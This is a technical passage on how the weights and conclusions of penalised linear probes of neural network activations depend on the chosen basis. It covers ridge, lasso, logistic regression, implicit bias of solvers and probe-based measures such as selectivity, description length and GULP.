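The old coordinates were uncorrelated, but the new ones have a correlation of 0.71. *Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression* (Massa, Jonker and Coolen, 2022) describes the same effect for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Overfitting without a penalty typically makes the estimated weights too large but leaves their direction roughly right. When the features are correlated, ridge shrinks the weights but typically also rotates them away from the true direction. Massa and colleagues regard this rotation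 as a major problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights.

Shears also occur in ordinary statistics. Analysts often code a three-category variable as two columns of zeros and ones, omitting the reference category. After centring, the omitted category's column is minus the sum of the other two, so switching the reference category is a shear combined with a reflection. Ham and Rothman report that switching it made shrinkage methods that depend on the basis perform worse. But the switch is reversible, so an analyst who started from the other coding would have seen an improvement.

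### Inner products between examples

The ridge probe's scores depend on the activations only through inner products. Let K = HHᵀ be the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of training examples, and let y be the vector of training labels. We can rewrite the ridge weights as

w = Hᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y.

A ridge probe's score for an input x is a weighted sum of the inner products between x and the training examples. The weights are the entries of (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K = HHᵀ is the Gram matrix of the training examples. Changing the basis by A turns K into HAᵀAHᵀ, so it affects ridge only by changing the inner products between examples.

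In the shear example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero. In the new basis they become (1, 2) and (1, 0), whose inner product is 1. The inner product of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) changes from zero to −1.

The argument also holds for a non-square matrix A that maps the activations into a space with more coordinates. If AᵀA = I, the Gram matrix and the scores stay the same. Harris proves this algebraically from the formula for the ridge weights.

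*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) uses a normalised Gram matrix to compare networks. A ridge probe's training scores are Gy, where y is the vector of labels and G = (1/n)H(C + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ. If the labels are random and uncorrelated with unit variance, the expected squared distance between two networks' scores is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between their G matrices.

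The result also applies to one network in two bases, so we can measure the effect of a basis without choosing a concept. For the shear with λ = 1, the expected squared distance is 0.1, while the expected squared length of the original score vector is 0.5. The typical change is therefore about 45% of the typical size of the scores. This average is over random labels, and the effect will probably be smaller for a real concept that lies mostly along directions with large variance.

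### Directions with large and small variance

Ridge shrinks the least-squares weights along each principal axis of the activations, multiplying their component along that axis by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance along the axis. Ding derives these factors from the singular value decomposition of the feature matrix. The component keeps 99% of its size if the variance is 100 times λ, half if the variance equals λ, and about 1% if the variance is a hundredth of λ.

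The stretch by 10 raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 100, so its factor rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

A shear changes both the principal axes and the variances along them. In the example, the variances become about 2.62 and 0.38, so ridge keeps 72% of the first component and 28% of the second. Scaled to unit variance and written in the old features, the components are p₁ = 0.85h₁ + 0.53h₂ and p₂ = 0.53h₁ − 0.85h₂. The least-squares score, 0.6h₁, is approximately 0.51p₁ + 0.32p₂, in which the h₂ terms cancel. Ridge shrinks this to about 0.37p₁ + 0.09p₂. Because the two components shrink by different amounts, the h₂ terms no longer cancel, and 0.12h₂ remains in the score.

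For a general change of basis A, the feature covariance C becomes ACAᵀ, and the eigenvalues of ACAᵀ are the variances that determine how much ridge shrinks each direction. Ridge can therefore shrink a direction almost to zero in one basis but hardly at all in another where its variance is large.

### How large λ has to be for the basis to matter

If C is invertible and λ is small, we can expand the formula for u in powers of λ:

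u ≈ C⁻¹c − λC⁻¹MC⁻¹c.

The first term is the least-squares solution, which is the same in every basis. The basis enters through the second term. Subtracting the same expansion with M = I gives the difference between the two probes:

u − w ≈ λC⁻¹(I − M)C⁻¹c.

For the shear example this is (0, 0.6λ), or (0, 0.006) at λ = 0.01, which matches the table. The full series converges only if λ is below the smallest eigenvalue of ACAᵀ, which is 0.38 here. At λ = 1, the approximation gives h₂ a weight of 0.6, but the true weight is 0.12.

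The basis therefore has a negligible effect when λ is far below the smallest relevant variance, but can have a large effect when λ is comparable to that variance or above it. The two factors of C⁻¹ determine which variances are relevant. The right factor picks out the directions that the least-squares solution uses, and the left factor amplifies any low-variance direction that M mixes with them.

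The direction of a ridge probe can depend on the basis even when λ is small compared with the variance of the feature that carries the concept. Suppose that h₂ in the shear example has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, and that λ is also 0.01. The original basis gives weights of (0.594, 0) and the sheared basis gives (0.596, 0.199), again about 18 degrees apart, although λ is only a hundredth of the variance of h₁. The scores hardly change, however, because h₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its contribution to the score therefore has a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.6 for h₁. In low-variance directions, a change of basis can change the weights substantially with little effect on the scores of typical inputs.

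With fewer examples than coordinates, the expansion doesn't apply, and making λ smaller doesn't remove the effect of the basis. If h₂ is zero for every training example, the training errors don't depend on u₂. The sheared basis then gives h₂ half the weight of h₁ at every positive λ, because u₂ = u₁/2 minimises the penalty. As λ goes to zero, the weights on h₁ and h₂ approach (0.6, 0) with the original basis and (0.6, 0.3) with the sheared one, so the probes agree on the training data but not on new inputs where h₂ isn't zero.

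In general, the limit is the vector with the smallest uᵀMu among those that best fit the training data. When the data don't determine the weights, many least-squares programs return the Moore–Penrose solution. This solution has the smallest ordinary norm of all the best fits, so, as Jin and colleagues point out, it also generally changes with the basis, even though the researcher has set no penalty.

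### Penalised logistic regression

The substitution w' = (Aᵀ)⁻¹u works for any loss that depends on the weights only through the scores. For logistic regression, the pulled-back probe u minimises the usual average loss plus λuᵀMu. There is no formula for u, but it equals the original probe w under the same condition as for ridge, Mw = w. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is −2λw in the old basis and −2λMu in the new one. If u = w, the two gradients are equal, so Mw = w. Conversely, if Mw = w, then w satisfies both conditions, and u = w because each problem has only one minimum. Rotations and reflections are again the only changes of basis that preserve the scores for every dataset.

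Jin and colleagues confirm that logistic regression becomes basis-independent if the researcher transforms the penalty along with the features, even when the training data don't span the whole space. But the probe still depends on the metric of the original basis.

For a logistic probe, a weighted covariance matrix replaces C near the solution. The method in *Better prediction by use of co-data* uses a matrix of this kind. Each example has weight p(1 − p), where p is the probe's probability for one of the classes, so no weight exceeds 1/4. With the losses as written here, the logistic penalty also enters as 2λ where ridge has λ. A given λ therefore affects a logistic probe roughly as a strength of at least 8λ would affect a ridge probe.

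In the shear example, solving numerically with λ = 1 gives a logistic probe of (0.133, 0) from the original basis and (0.230, 0.108) from the sheared basis, about 25 degrees apart. Ridge probes with λ = 8 would differ by the same angle.

Whether a published λ is small also depends on how the paper scales the penalty. *RAPTOR* (2026), which uses ridge-penalised logistic probes, divides λ by twice the number of coordinates. With 4096 coordinates, a λ of 1 in that paper is equivalent to about 0.00012 in this report.

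An example's weight p(1 − p) approaches zero as the probe classifies it more confidently, so the penalty has more influence when the classes are easier to separate. If a plane separates the classes completely, the probe's coefficients grow without limit as λ goes to zero, and its decision plane approaches the one with the widest margin, the distance to the nearest training examples. Distances depend on the basis, so two bases can lead to different planes even as the penalty vanishes.

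## Which transformations each penalty ignores

For a ridge or penalised logistic probe, only rotations and reflections preserve the scores on every dataset. Other penalties have different invariance groups, and some fitting methods depend on the basis even when the researcher sets no penalty.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe by minimising a loss that depends on the weights w only through the scores, plus a penalty λR(w). Fitting weights w' to the transformed activations Ah is equivalent to choosing the pulled-back probe u = Aᵀw' to minimise the old loss plus λR(A⁻ᵀu), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. If R(A⁻ᵀu) = R(u) for every u, this objective is the same as in the old basis. If it also has a unique minimiser, both fits give the same u, so every input keeps its score.

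Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, derive this rule for any model that first multiplies its input by a matrix of fitted weights, so the rule also covers small neural networks used as probes. Harris expresses the idea in category theory, which describes a type of space together with the permitted maps between such spaces. The more maps we permit, the more invariances a learning algorithm needs.

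If there is more than one minimum, reordering the coordinates can change the probe's scores. For example, if two coordinates are identical in the training data, the sum of absolute weights is the same however we divide a positive weight between them. Coordinate descent, a common solver that updates one weight at a time, puts all the weight on whichever coordinate comes first, so their order can affect the scores of new inputs in which the two differ.

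### Seven penalties and limits

| Penalty or limit | What it measures | Changes of basis that preserve the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 (ridge) | Sum of squared weights | Rotations and reflections |
| L1 (lasso) | Sum of absolute weights | Reordering coordinates and flipping signs |
| Elastic net | A mixture of L1 and squared L2 | The same as L1 |
| Group lasso | Sum of the lengths of each group's weight vector | Rotations and reflections within groups, and swapping groups of equal size |
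| Nuclear norm | Sum of the singular values of a weight matrix | Rotations and reflections |
| Rank limit | Rank of a weight matrix | Every invertible map |
| Limit on non-zero coefficients | Number of non-zero weights | Reordering coordinates and rescaling each one |

A linear map leaves the L2 or L1 penalty unchanged exactly when it maps the set of weight vectors with a penalty of at most 1 onto itself. With two coordinates, the L2 set is a disc, which any rotation maps onto itself. The L1 set is a square with its corners on the axes. A linear map that preserves the square must send corners to corners, so it can only swap the axes or flip their signs.

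The elastic net adds a multiple of the L1 penalty to a multiple of the squared L2 penalty. Doubling the weights doubles the L1 term and quadruples the L2 term, so a change of basis has to preserve each term separately. The elastic net is also more sensitive to a common scale factor than either penalty alone. If every activation is multiplied by 10, the weights that give the same scores have an L1 term 10 times smaller and an L2 term 100 times smaller, and no single change of λ can offset both.

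Group lasso tends to set the weights of whole groups to zero. A researcher could make each attention head a group to find out which heads carry a concept, and rotating the value vectors within a head would not change which heads are selected. But the network's weights can compensate for any invertible linear map of the value vectors, including stretches, and stretching the vectors can change which heads group lasso selects. Limiting the number of heads with non-zero probe weights would avoid this problem, as long as the data determine the probe's weights.

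A probe for several classes has a weight matrix W with one row per class, and a change of basis replaces W with WA⁻¹. A nuclear norm penalty favours matrices of low rank, which make the probe's scores depend on only a few directions. Rotations preserve the nuclear norm because they don't change the singular values. No other map preserves it for every matrix, because the nuclear norm of a matrix with a single non-zero row is the length of that row, and only rotations preserve the length of every row.

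A hard limit on the rank is the only penalty here that every invertible map preserves, since WA⁻¹ has the same rank as W. But it doesn't constrain a probe for a single yes-or-no concept, because a matrix with one row has a rank of at most 1. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many matrices within the limit can fit the data equally well, so the condition that there is only one minimum fails.

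A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients is also unaffected by rescaling each feature separately, since dividing a non-zero weight by 10 doesn't make it zero. This suits ReLU neurons, which can be reordered or rescaled by positive factors without changing the network's outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are adjusted to match.

### How a rotation turns one coordinate into two

The inputs in the opening example are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so under an L1 penalty each weight is that coordinate's covariance with the label, moved towards zero by λ/2 and stopping at zero. If the label is h₁ and λ = 1, the weights are (0.5, 0), so the probe uses only the first coordinate.

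Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one sign, which doesn't affect the L1 penalty, gives the coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Each has a covariance of 0.71 with the label, and the L1 probe gives each a weight of 0.21. These weights are equivalent to (0.29, 0) in the old coordinates, so the scores are 41% smaller than before the rotation. They shrink more because the same scores now need weights whose absolute values sum to √2 times as much.

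The rotation can also change which inputs score highest. If the label is h₁ + 0.4h₂, the L1 probe fitted in the original basis again has weights (0.5, 0). The one fitted in the rotated basis has weights (0.49, 0), which become (0.35, 0.35) in the original coordinates. The first probe gives h₂ no weight and the second gives it the same weight as h₁, so the input (1, −1) scores 0.5 with the first and zero with the second. Ridge gives weights of (0.5, 0.2) in the original coordinates whichever basis is used for fitting.

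This dependence helps when only a few features in the chosen basis are relevant to the label. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that for every rotation-invariant learning method, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, but the number of training examples the method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of features. For L1-penalised logistic regression, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features.

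Ng also ran simulations with 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1000 features overall. The L1 error stayed very low, while the L2 error rapidly approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Probing often involves similar numbers of examples and coordinates. But L1 has this advantage only if the concept lies on a few of the coordinates the researcher uses. A random rotation of Ng's features would spread the relevant one over all the coordinates and remove the advantage.

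### Locating a concept in particular neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes with at most k non-zero coefficients to find which neurons respond to a concept. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features of text, such as its language or the occupation of a person it mentions. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as whether the text is Python code. In early layers, many features required combinations of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

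This kind of conclusion requires a reason to prefer the neuron basis. For Gurnee and colleagues, the reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so they probe MLP neurons rather than the residual stream, where they see no reason to expect sparsity apart from quirks of the optimiser. The weights can absorb rotations of a residual stream with RMSNorm, so two networks with identical outputs can have residual streams that differ by a rotation. L1 probes on these two streams could select different coordinates, while ridge probes would give the same scores.

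Gurnee and colleagues' way of selecting neurons also depends on scale, even though the limit of k neurons doesn't. Finding the best k neurons exactly is feasible only for small k, and the search first keeps the neurons whose mean activations differ most between the two classes. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 makes this difference ten times as large. Ranking neurons by their mutual information with the label, an alternative they mention, would avoid this problem.

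Some independent evidence suggests that neurons are a useful basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The set was about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons as the units than with the coordinates of the MLP's output, and with a better attribution method about 200 neurons were enough. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity that acts on each neuron. However, the comparison isn't a pure change of basis, because an MLP has more neurons than output coordinates, so the matrix between them has no inverse.

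*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives evidence from transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Training doesn't use the MLP's neurons, so a transcoder could learn quite different features. But in late layers, around half or more of the feature activations came from features whose input and output weights closely matched a single neuron's. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, the share was near zero, which fits the early-layer results of Gurnee and colleagues. I would trust a claim about a single neuron more in a late layer than in an early one.

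Even in a good basis, a high AUROC for one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept. In the rotated version of the example with the label h₁, either coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.875, although neither is the concept. In a more extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski used sparse probes on neurons to detect 1500 two-word phrases, with a mean AUROC of 0.988. But in the text on which each chosen unit was most active, almost none of the neurons were responding to the target phrase, compared with 75.6% of the transcoder features.

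### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that individual latents match concepts better than individual neurons do. If so, L1 probes on latents should need fewer examples than L1 probes on neurons.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with probes on raw activations across 113 binary classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference between class means. The five methods used on raw activations included L2-penalised logistic regression. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with the SAE probes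 among the candidates and once without. The SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

The experiment changes the penalty and the features at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses the same pairing, L1 for latents and L2 for raw activations, and reports that varying the type of penalty made no difference to performance. The penalty therefore probably doesn't explain the disappointing results. SAE latents are also not a basis in the sense used here, because there are more of them than coordinates, the encoder is nonlinear, and the reconstruction loses some information.

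The dictionary has no clear advantage over neurons either. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the 113-task comparison to neurons and transcoder features, and neurons did at least as well overall as each of the eight transcoders. The tasks where transcoders won consistently involved detecting particular two-word phrases.

A concept can also be missing from the individual latents but easy to decode from the full activation. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicts errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passes the validation tests for the same task. A failed one-coordinate probe therefore does not show that the information is absent.

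### Preferences without a written penalty

Setting λ to zero makes a least-squares probe basis-independent only if the data determine the weights uniquely and the solver runs until it reaches them. Otherwise the choice of solver also affects the result, usually in a way that depends on the basis.

Gradient descent on the squared error starts from w = 0 and repeatedly replaces w with w + η(c − Cw), where η sets the step size. If the researcher runs it on Ah, the pulled-back probe follows

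u ← u + ηAᵀA(c − Cu).

The matrix AᵀA is the inverse of the metric M from the ridge penalty. In the original basis, t steps of gradient descent from zero with step size η recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ of the least-squares weight along a principal axis with variance s. Early stopping therefore resembles ridge, which recovers a fraction s/(s + λ), because both keep more of the weight along axes with larger variance.

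In the opening example, with η = 0.01, ten steps give (0.096, 0.096) in the original basis. After the stretch by 10, the first coordinate reaches its final value in a single step, and ten steps give (1, 0.096) in the original units. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that rotations and reflections preserve the scores after any fixed number of steps from zero.

Training for longer removes the difference here because the four examples span the space. With fewer examples than coordinates, the difference never disappears. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains which of the infinitely many perfect fits gradient descent reaches. Every gradient is a weighted sum of training activations, so the weights never leave the span of those activations. The only perfect fit in that span is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Direction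 Matters* (2020) gives a formula for this fit, which is Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y in the notation used here, and shows that gradient descent on randomly chosen examples is biased towards the same fit.

For example, suppose the training set contains only (1, 2) with the label 1 and (−1, −2) with the label −1. Gradient descent from zero reaches w = (0.2, 0.4). Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 before training changes the result to (0.96, 0.02), written in the original coordinates. Both probes fit the training data perfectly, but they give the new input (1, −1) scores of −0.2 and 0.94 respectively.

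A researcher who varies the solver's settings may not notice this dependence. For the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent started from zero reaches the same perfect fit regardless of step size or momentum. Changing the metric can change the fit, because if each gradient is multiplied by the inverse of a fixed metric, as in the update for u above, the limit is the perfect fit with the smallest norm in that metric.

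Logistic regression has a similar preference when a plane separates the classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that without a penalty the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one with the widest margin. As λ goes to zero, an L2-penalised probe approaches the same plane. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the role of the widest margin here to that of the smallest norm in regression. For the two training examples above, the limiting direction is (1, 2) in the original basis and (50, 1) after the stretch, a difference of 62 degrees.

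Training of real probes may stop well before this limit. Soudry and colleagues show that the error in the probe's direction usually shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. They also point out that Adam tends toward a different solution than plain gradient descent. If the software treats the intercept as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², so even adding a constant vector to all activations can change the probe.

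### The penalty as a prior

Other penalties, like ridge, can be read as priors, which are probability distributions over the weights before the researcher sees any labels. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood (up to a constant factor), minimising the loss plus λR(w) gives the most probable weights under a prior density proportional to exp(−κR(w)), where κ grows with λ. The general rule is then that a change of basis preserves the scores if it preserves the prior.

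The ridge prior has spherical contours, while the L1 penalty corresponds to independent Laplace priors, whose contours have corners on the axes. A spherical prior on the new weights w' implies a spherical prior on u only if A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant.

Under the shear from the previous section, the prior on u is non-spherical. Its covariance is proportional to AᵀA, which gives the weights on h₁ and h₂ a correlation of 0.71. Evidence for a positive weight on h₁ therefore also raises the most probable weight on h₂, which is why the probe used a feature unrelated to the label. Ridge is neutral only between directions in the chosen basis, even if a researcher chooses it to avoid assuming which features matter.

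Unpenalised least squares corresponds to a flat prior on the weights, which stays flat in every basis. But when the data don't determine the weights, a flat prior leaves infinitely many solutions equally probable, so the result depends on the solver.

*Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) studies which convex preference among the perfect fits gives the best predictions. The best preference is exactly the squared Euclidean norm when the true weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and either the labels contain no noise or the features have the same variance in every direction. This supports the usual minimum-norm solution only when there is already reason to believe that the true weights are spherically distributed in the basis used.

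## What changes in the conclusions drawn from probes

A network may represent a concept even when a penalised probe for it does no better than guessing. Ridge shrinks the weights most along directions in which the features vary little, so a ridge probe can miss a concept that lies along one of them.

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, h₂ equals 0.1y, and h₁ is normally distributed noise with variance 1. The label is exactly 10h₂, so least squares without a penalty predicts it perfectly. But in a training set of 100 examples, h₁ typically has a chance correlation of about 0.1 with the label. If the correlation is exactly 0.1 and λ = 1, the ridge probe's weights are about 0.050 on h₁ and 0.099 on h₂. On new inputs, the concept moves the score by 0.01 in the right direction, while h₁ adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The accuracy is therefore 58%. If the researcher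 multiplies h₂ by 10 before fitting, the concept moves the score by 0.5, the noise falls to 0.025, and the accuracy is almost 100%.

With a lighter penalty, the probe would also have found the concept. In the original basis, its accuracy is 86% at λ = 0.1 and almost 100% at λ = 0.01, so a researcher who chose λ using validation data would probably have found it.

Choosing λ may not help when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 1000 coordinates, where one coordinate carries the concept and equals 0.1y, and the others are independent noise with variance 1. The ridge probe's accuracy is then about 50.1% at every λ, because the concept adds or subtracts only 0.01 in the inner product between two examples, while the noise gives that inner product a standard deviation of about 32. Multiplying the concept's coordinate by 100 raises its contribution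 to 100, and the accuracy is then close to 100% at every λ.

A successful probe is therefore safer evidence than a failed one. If a probe predicts well on held-out data in one basis, the researcher can rewrite it for any other basis without changing its scores, so the concept is linearly decodable in all of them. A failed probe only shows that one fitting method, in one basis and with a given number of examples, didn't find the concept. A network may be unlikely to use a direction with so little variance, but that claim needs separate evidence.

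### Comparing layers

If a researcher uses the same λ at every layer of a transformer, the penalty is usually heavier at early layers than at late ones, because the activations grow with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes this growth to each layer adding its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Heimersheim and Turner found exponential growth in several language models. If each added vector is perpendicular to the stream and its length is a fixed fraction q of the stream's, each addition multiplies the stream's norm by √(1 + q²), so the norm grows exponentially. Perpendicular additions of constant length would make the norm grow more slowly, roughly as the square root of the depth.

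*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at "layer 31". That model has only 16 layers, so the numbering may count attention and MLP steps separately. If the standard deviations also grew about 100-fold, a fixed λ would be about 10,000 times smaller relative to the variances at the end of the network than at the start.

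Unequal penalties can make a concept seem to emerge with depth. Suppose that three successive layers contain the activations from the two-coordinate example above, multiplied by 1, 3.2 and 10. With λ = 1 at each layer, the probes have accuracies of 58%, 86% and almost 100%. A researcher would probably conclude that the network builds up the concept gradually, although all three layers carry the same information in the same arrangement.

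However, the mean norm probably overstates how unequal the penalties are. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a few very large coordinates can dominate the norm but stay roughly constant across inputs, so they add little variance. Centring removes the constant part, so a ridge probe with a free intercept depends only on the part that varies. Researchers should therefore compare the total variance at each layer (the sum of the diagonal entries of C) instead of the mean norm.

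Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a transformer design that limits the growth of the residual-stream norm. For one model size, the norm is about 120 times smaller than in an ordinary transformer. If the variances fell in proportion to the squared norm, the same λ would be about 14,000 times larger relative to the variances in the redesigned network.

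Choosing λ separately for each layer corrects for differences in overall scale, but not for differences in how layers distribute variance across directions. If a concept's direction has a tenth of the total variance at one layer and a thousandth at the next, the concept will be harder to recover with ridge at the second layer, even if an unpenalised probe with enough data would do equally well at both.

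### How easily a probe can extract a concept

Some researchers measure how much the probe itself has to learn, as well as its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assign every word in the vocabulary a random label and train a probe to predict it. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

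In the main example, the probes use the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe reaches 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network is slightly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but its selectivity is only 4.5. At ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy falls to 96.6% and its selectivity rises to 31.4, so the first layer ranks higher on accuracy but lower on selectivity.

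Selectivity doesn't involve the size of the weights, so it depends on the basis only if the fitted probes do. The dependence is probably small for the linear probes on ELMo. They have no weight penalty by default, and the training set has about 950,000 words for 1024 coordinates, so the data largely determine the weights.

The dependence can be much larger with a penalty and few examples. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 1000 coordinates and 100 training examples, one coordinate carries the concept with a standard deviation of 2 and another carries the control label with a standard deviation of 1. Ridge probes are then about 90% accurate for the concept and 63% accurate for the control label, so the selectivity is about 27 points. Doubling the second coordinate raises the control accuracy to about 90%, which reduces the selectivity to roughly zero.

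Hewitt and Liang also tried several ways to make probes more selective, and these depend on the basis to different degrees. Their preferred linear probe has a weight matrix of rank 10, a limit that every invertible map preserves. It reaches 97.0% with a selectivity of 33.0. For predicting grammatical links between words, they chose a penalty on the squared weights, which only rotations and reflections preserve. They also tried dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training. For a least-squares probe that drops each coordinate with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, dropout adds on average

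p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ wⱼ²Cⱼⱼ

to the loss, where Cⱼⱼ is the variance of coordinate j. Rescaling single coordinates doesn't change this penalty, but rotating them does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. With a penalised probe, I would first want to see that the gap between the probe and its control survives a change of basis. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), penalised probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the chain, so that only the position helps predict them. The AUROC exceeds the control's for all 50 probes at the main layers, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gaps this large are unlikely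 to be entirely due to the basis. But the control probes reuse the penalty strength chosen for the real labels, so a change of basis could affect the controls directly and also through that choice.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, and count the bits needed to send both the labels and the probe. At ELMo's word-embedding layer, probes are more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on part-of-speech tagging (93.7%), but the control task needs 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for part-of-speech tagging.

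The figures of 163 and 267 come from the variational code, which counts the bits for the weights explicitly. It compares a fitted distribution over the weights with a prior that sender and receiver agree on in advance. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the fitted distribution for one weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Stretching the coordinate by a factor of 10 changes these to 0.1 and 0.01. The smaller mean takes fewer bits under the prior, but specifying the weight ten times as precisely adds about 3.3 bits, so the total rises by about 2.6 bits. The same stretch makes ridge shrink the weight less, so ridge and the variational code can give different answers about which basis makes a concept easier to extract.

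A linear probe for 45 labels and 1024 coordinates has 46,080 weights, so multiplying every activation by 10 could lengthen the code by up to 153 kilobits with this prior, almost as much as the whole 163-kilobit code. Voita and Titov use a different prior, which favours sparse weights and removes whole neurons. With that prior, their part-of-speech probe for the embedding layer kept 406 of its 1024 input coordinates. A rotation would probably change that number, because it would mix the useful coordinates with the others.

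Their second method, the online code, doesn't need a prior. It trains an ordinary probe on a small part of the data, uses it to encode the labels of the next part, and repeats this with more and more data. The basis affects the result only through how each probe is trained, and its effect is largest at the beginning, when examples are scarce. In their smallest dataset, which has 6851 examples of relations such as cause and effect, the method encodes the first quarter of the labels without training any probe on more than about 860 examples, although the probes' inputs have at least 1024 coordinates.

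The two codes gave similar results, which were stable across ten probe settings and five random seeds. This is good evidence that those choices don't matter much, but all the probes used the same basis. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), for example, still uses description length, and defines the shortest code relative to a class of models. Changing the basis can change the number of bits needed to specify a particular linear probe, even though the class of linear probes stays the same.

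Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that no single number is enough, and plot probes' accuracy against their complexity. They note that description length depends on the prior, so a researcher could choose a prior that favours particular probes. (Their example, a normal prior, corresponds to a ridge penalty, not to the nuclear norm as they write.) They measure complexity by the nuclear norm and rank of the weight matrix, and by how accurately the probe memorises shuffled training labels.

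Their most surprising result is that, with simple probes, a representation that only identifies each word seems to encode more grammar than BERT. With the nuclear norm, this comparison depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying BERT's activations by 10 would cut the norm of every BERT probe to a tenth without changing its scores, so BERT would look much easier to probe. A more basic explanation for the result is that a word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech, which rescaling wouldn't change.

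| Measure | What it compares or counts | How the basis affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Accuracy on real and random labels | Through the fitting method |
| Variational code | Bits for the labels and the weights | Through the prior on the weights |
| Online code | Bits for labels predicted from growing subsets | Through the fitting method |
| Nuclear norm | Size of the weight matrix | Directly, unless the change is a rotation or reflection |
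| Rank | Number of independent directions used | Not at all for a given set of scores |
| Memorisation | Training accuracy on shuffled labels | Through the fitting method |

### How similar two networks are

Researchers also use probes to compare networks. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, treat two networks as similar if ridge probes trained on them make similar predictions for every possible target. Let h(x) and g(x) be the two networks' activations for an input x, centred and scaled so that their mean squared length is 1. For a target y(x), let w and v be the ridge weights fitted to h and g with the same λ. The GULP distance is

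d_λ(h, g) = sup √E(wᵀh(x) − vᵀg(x))²,

where E is the average over inputs, and sup is the largest value over all targets with a mean square of at most 1.

For any λ above zero, the distance is zero only if g is a rotation or reflection of h. To prove this, Boix-Adserà and colleagues multiply each network's activations by (C + λI)^(−1/2), where C is that network's covariance matrix. If the distance is zero, the transformed activations have the same inner products for every pair of inputs, so they differ only by a rotation or reflection. They then show that the original activations must differ by the same rotation or reflection. At λ = 0, the distance is zero whenever an invertible linear map relates g and h.

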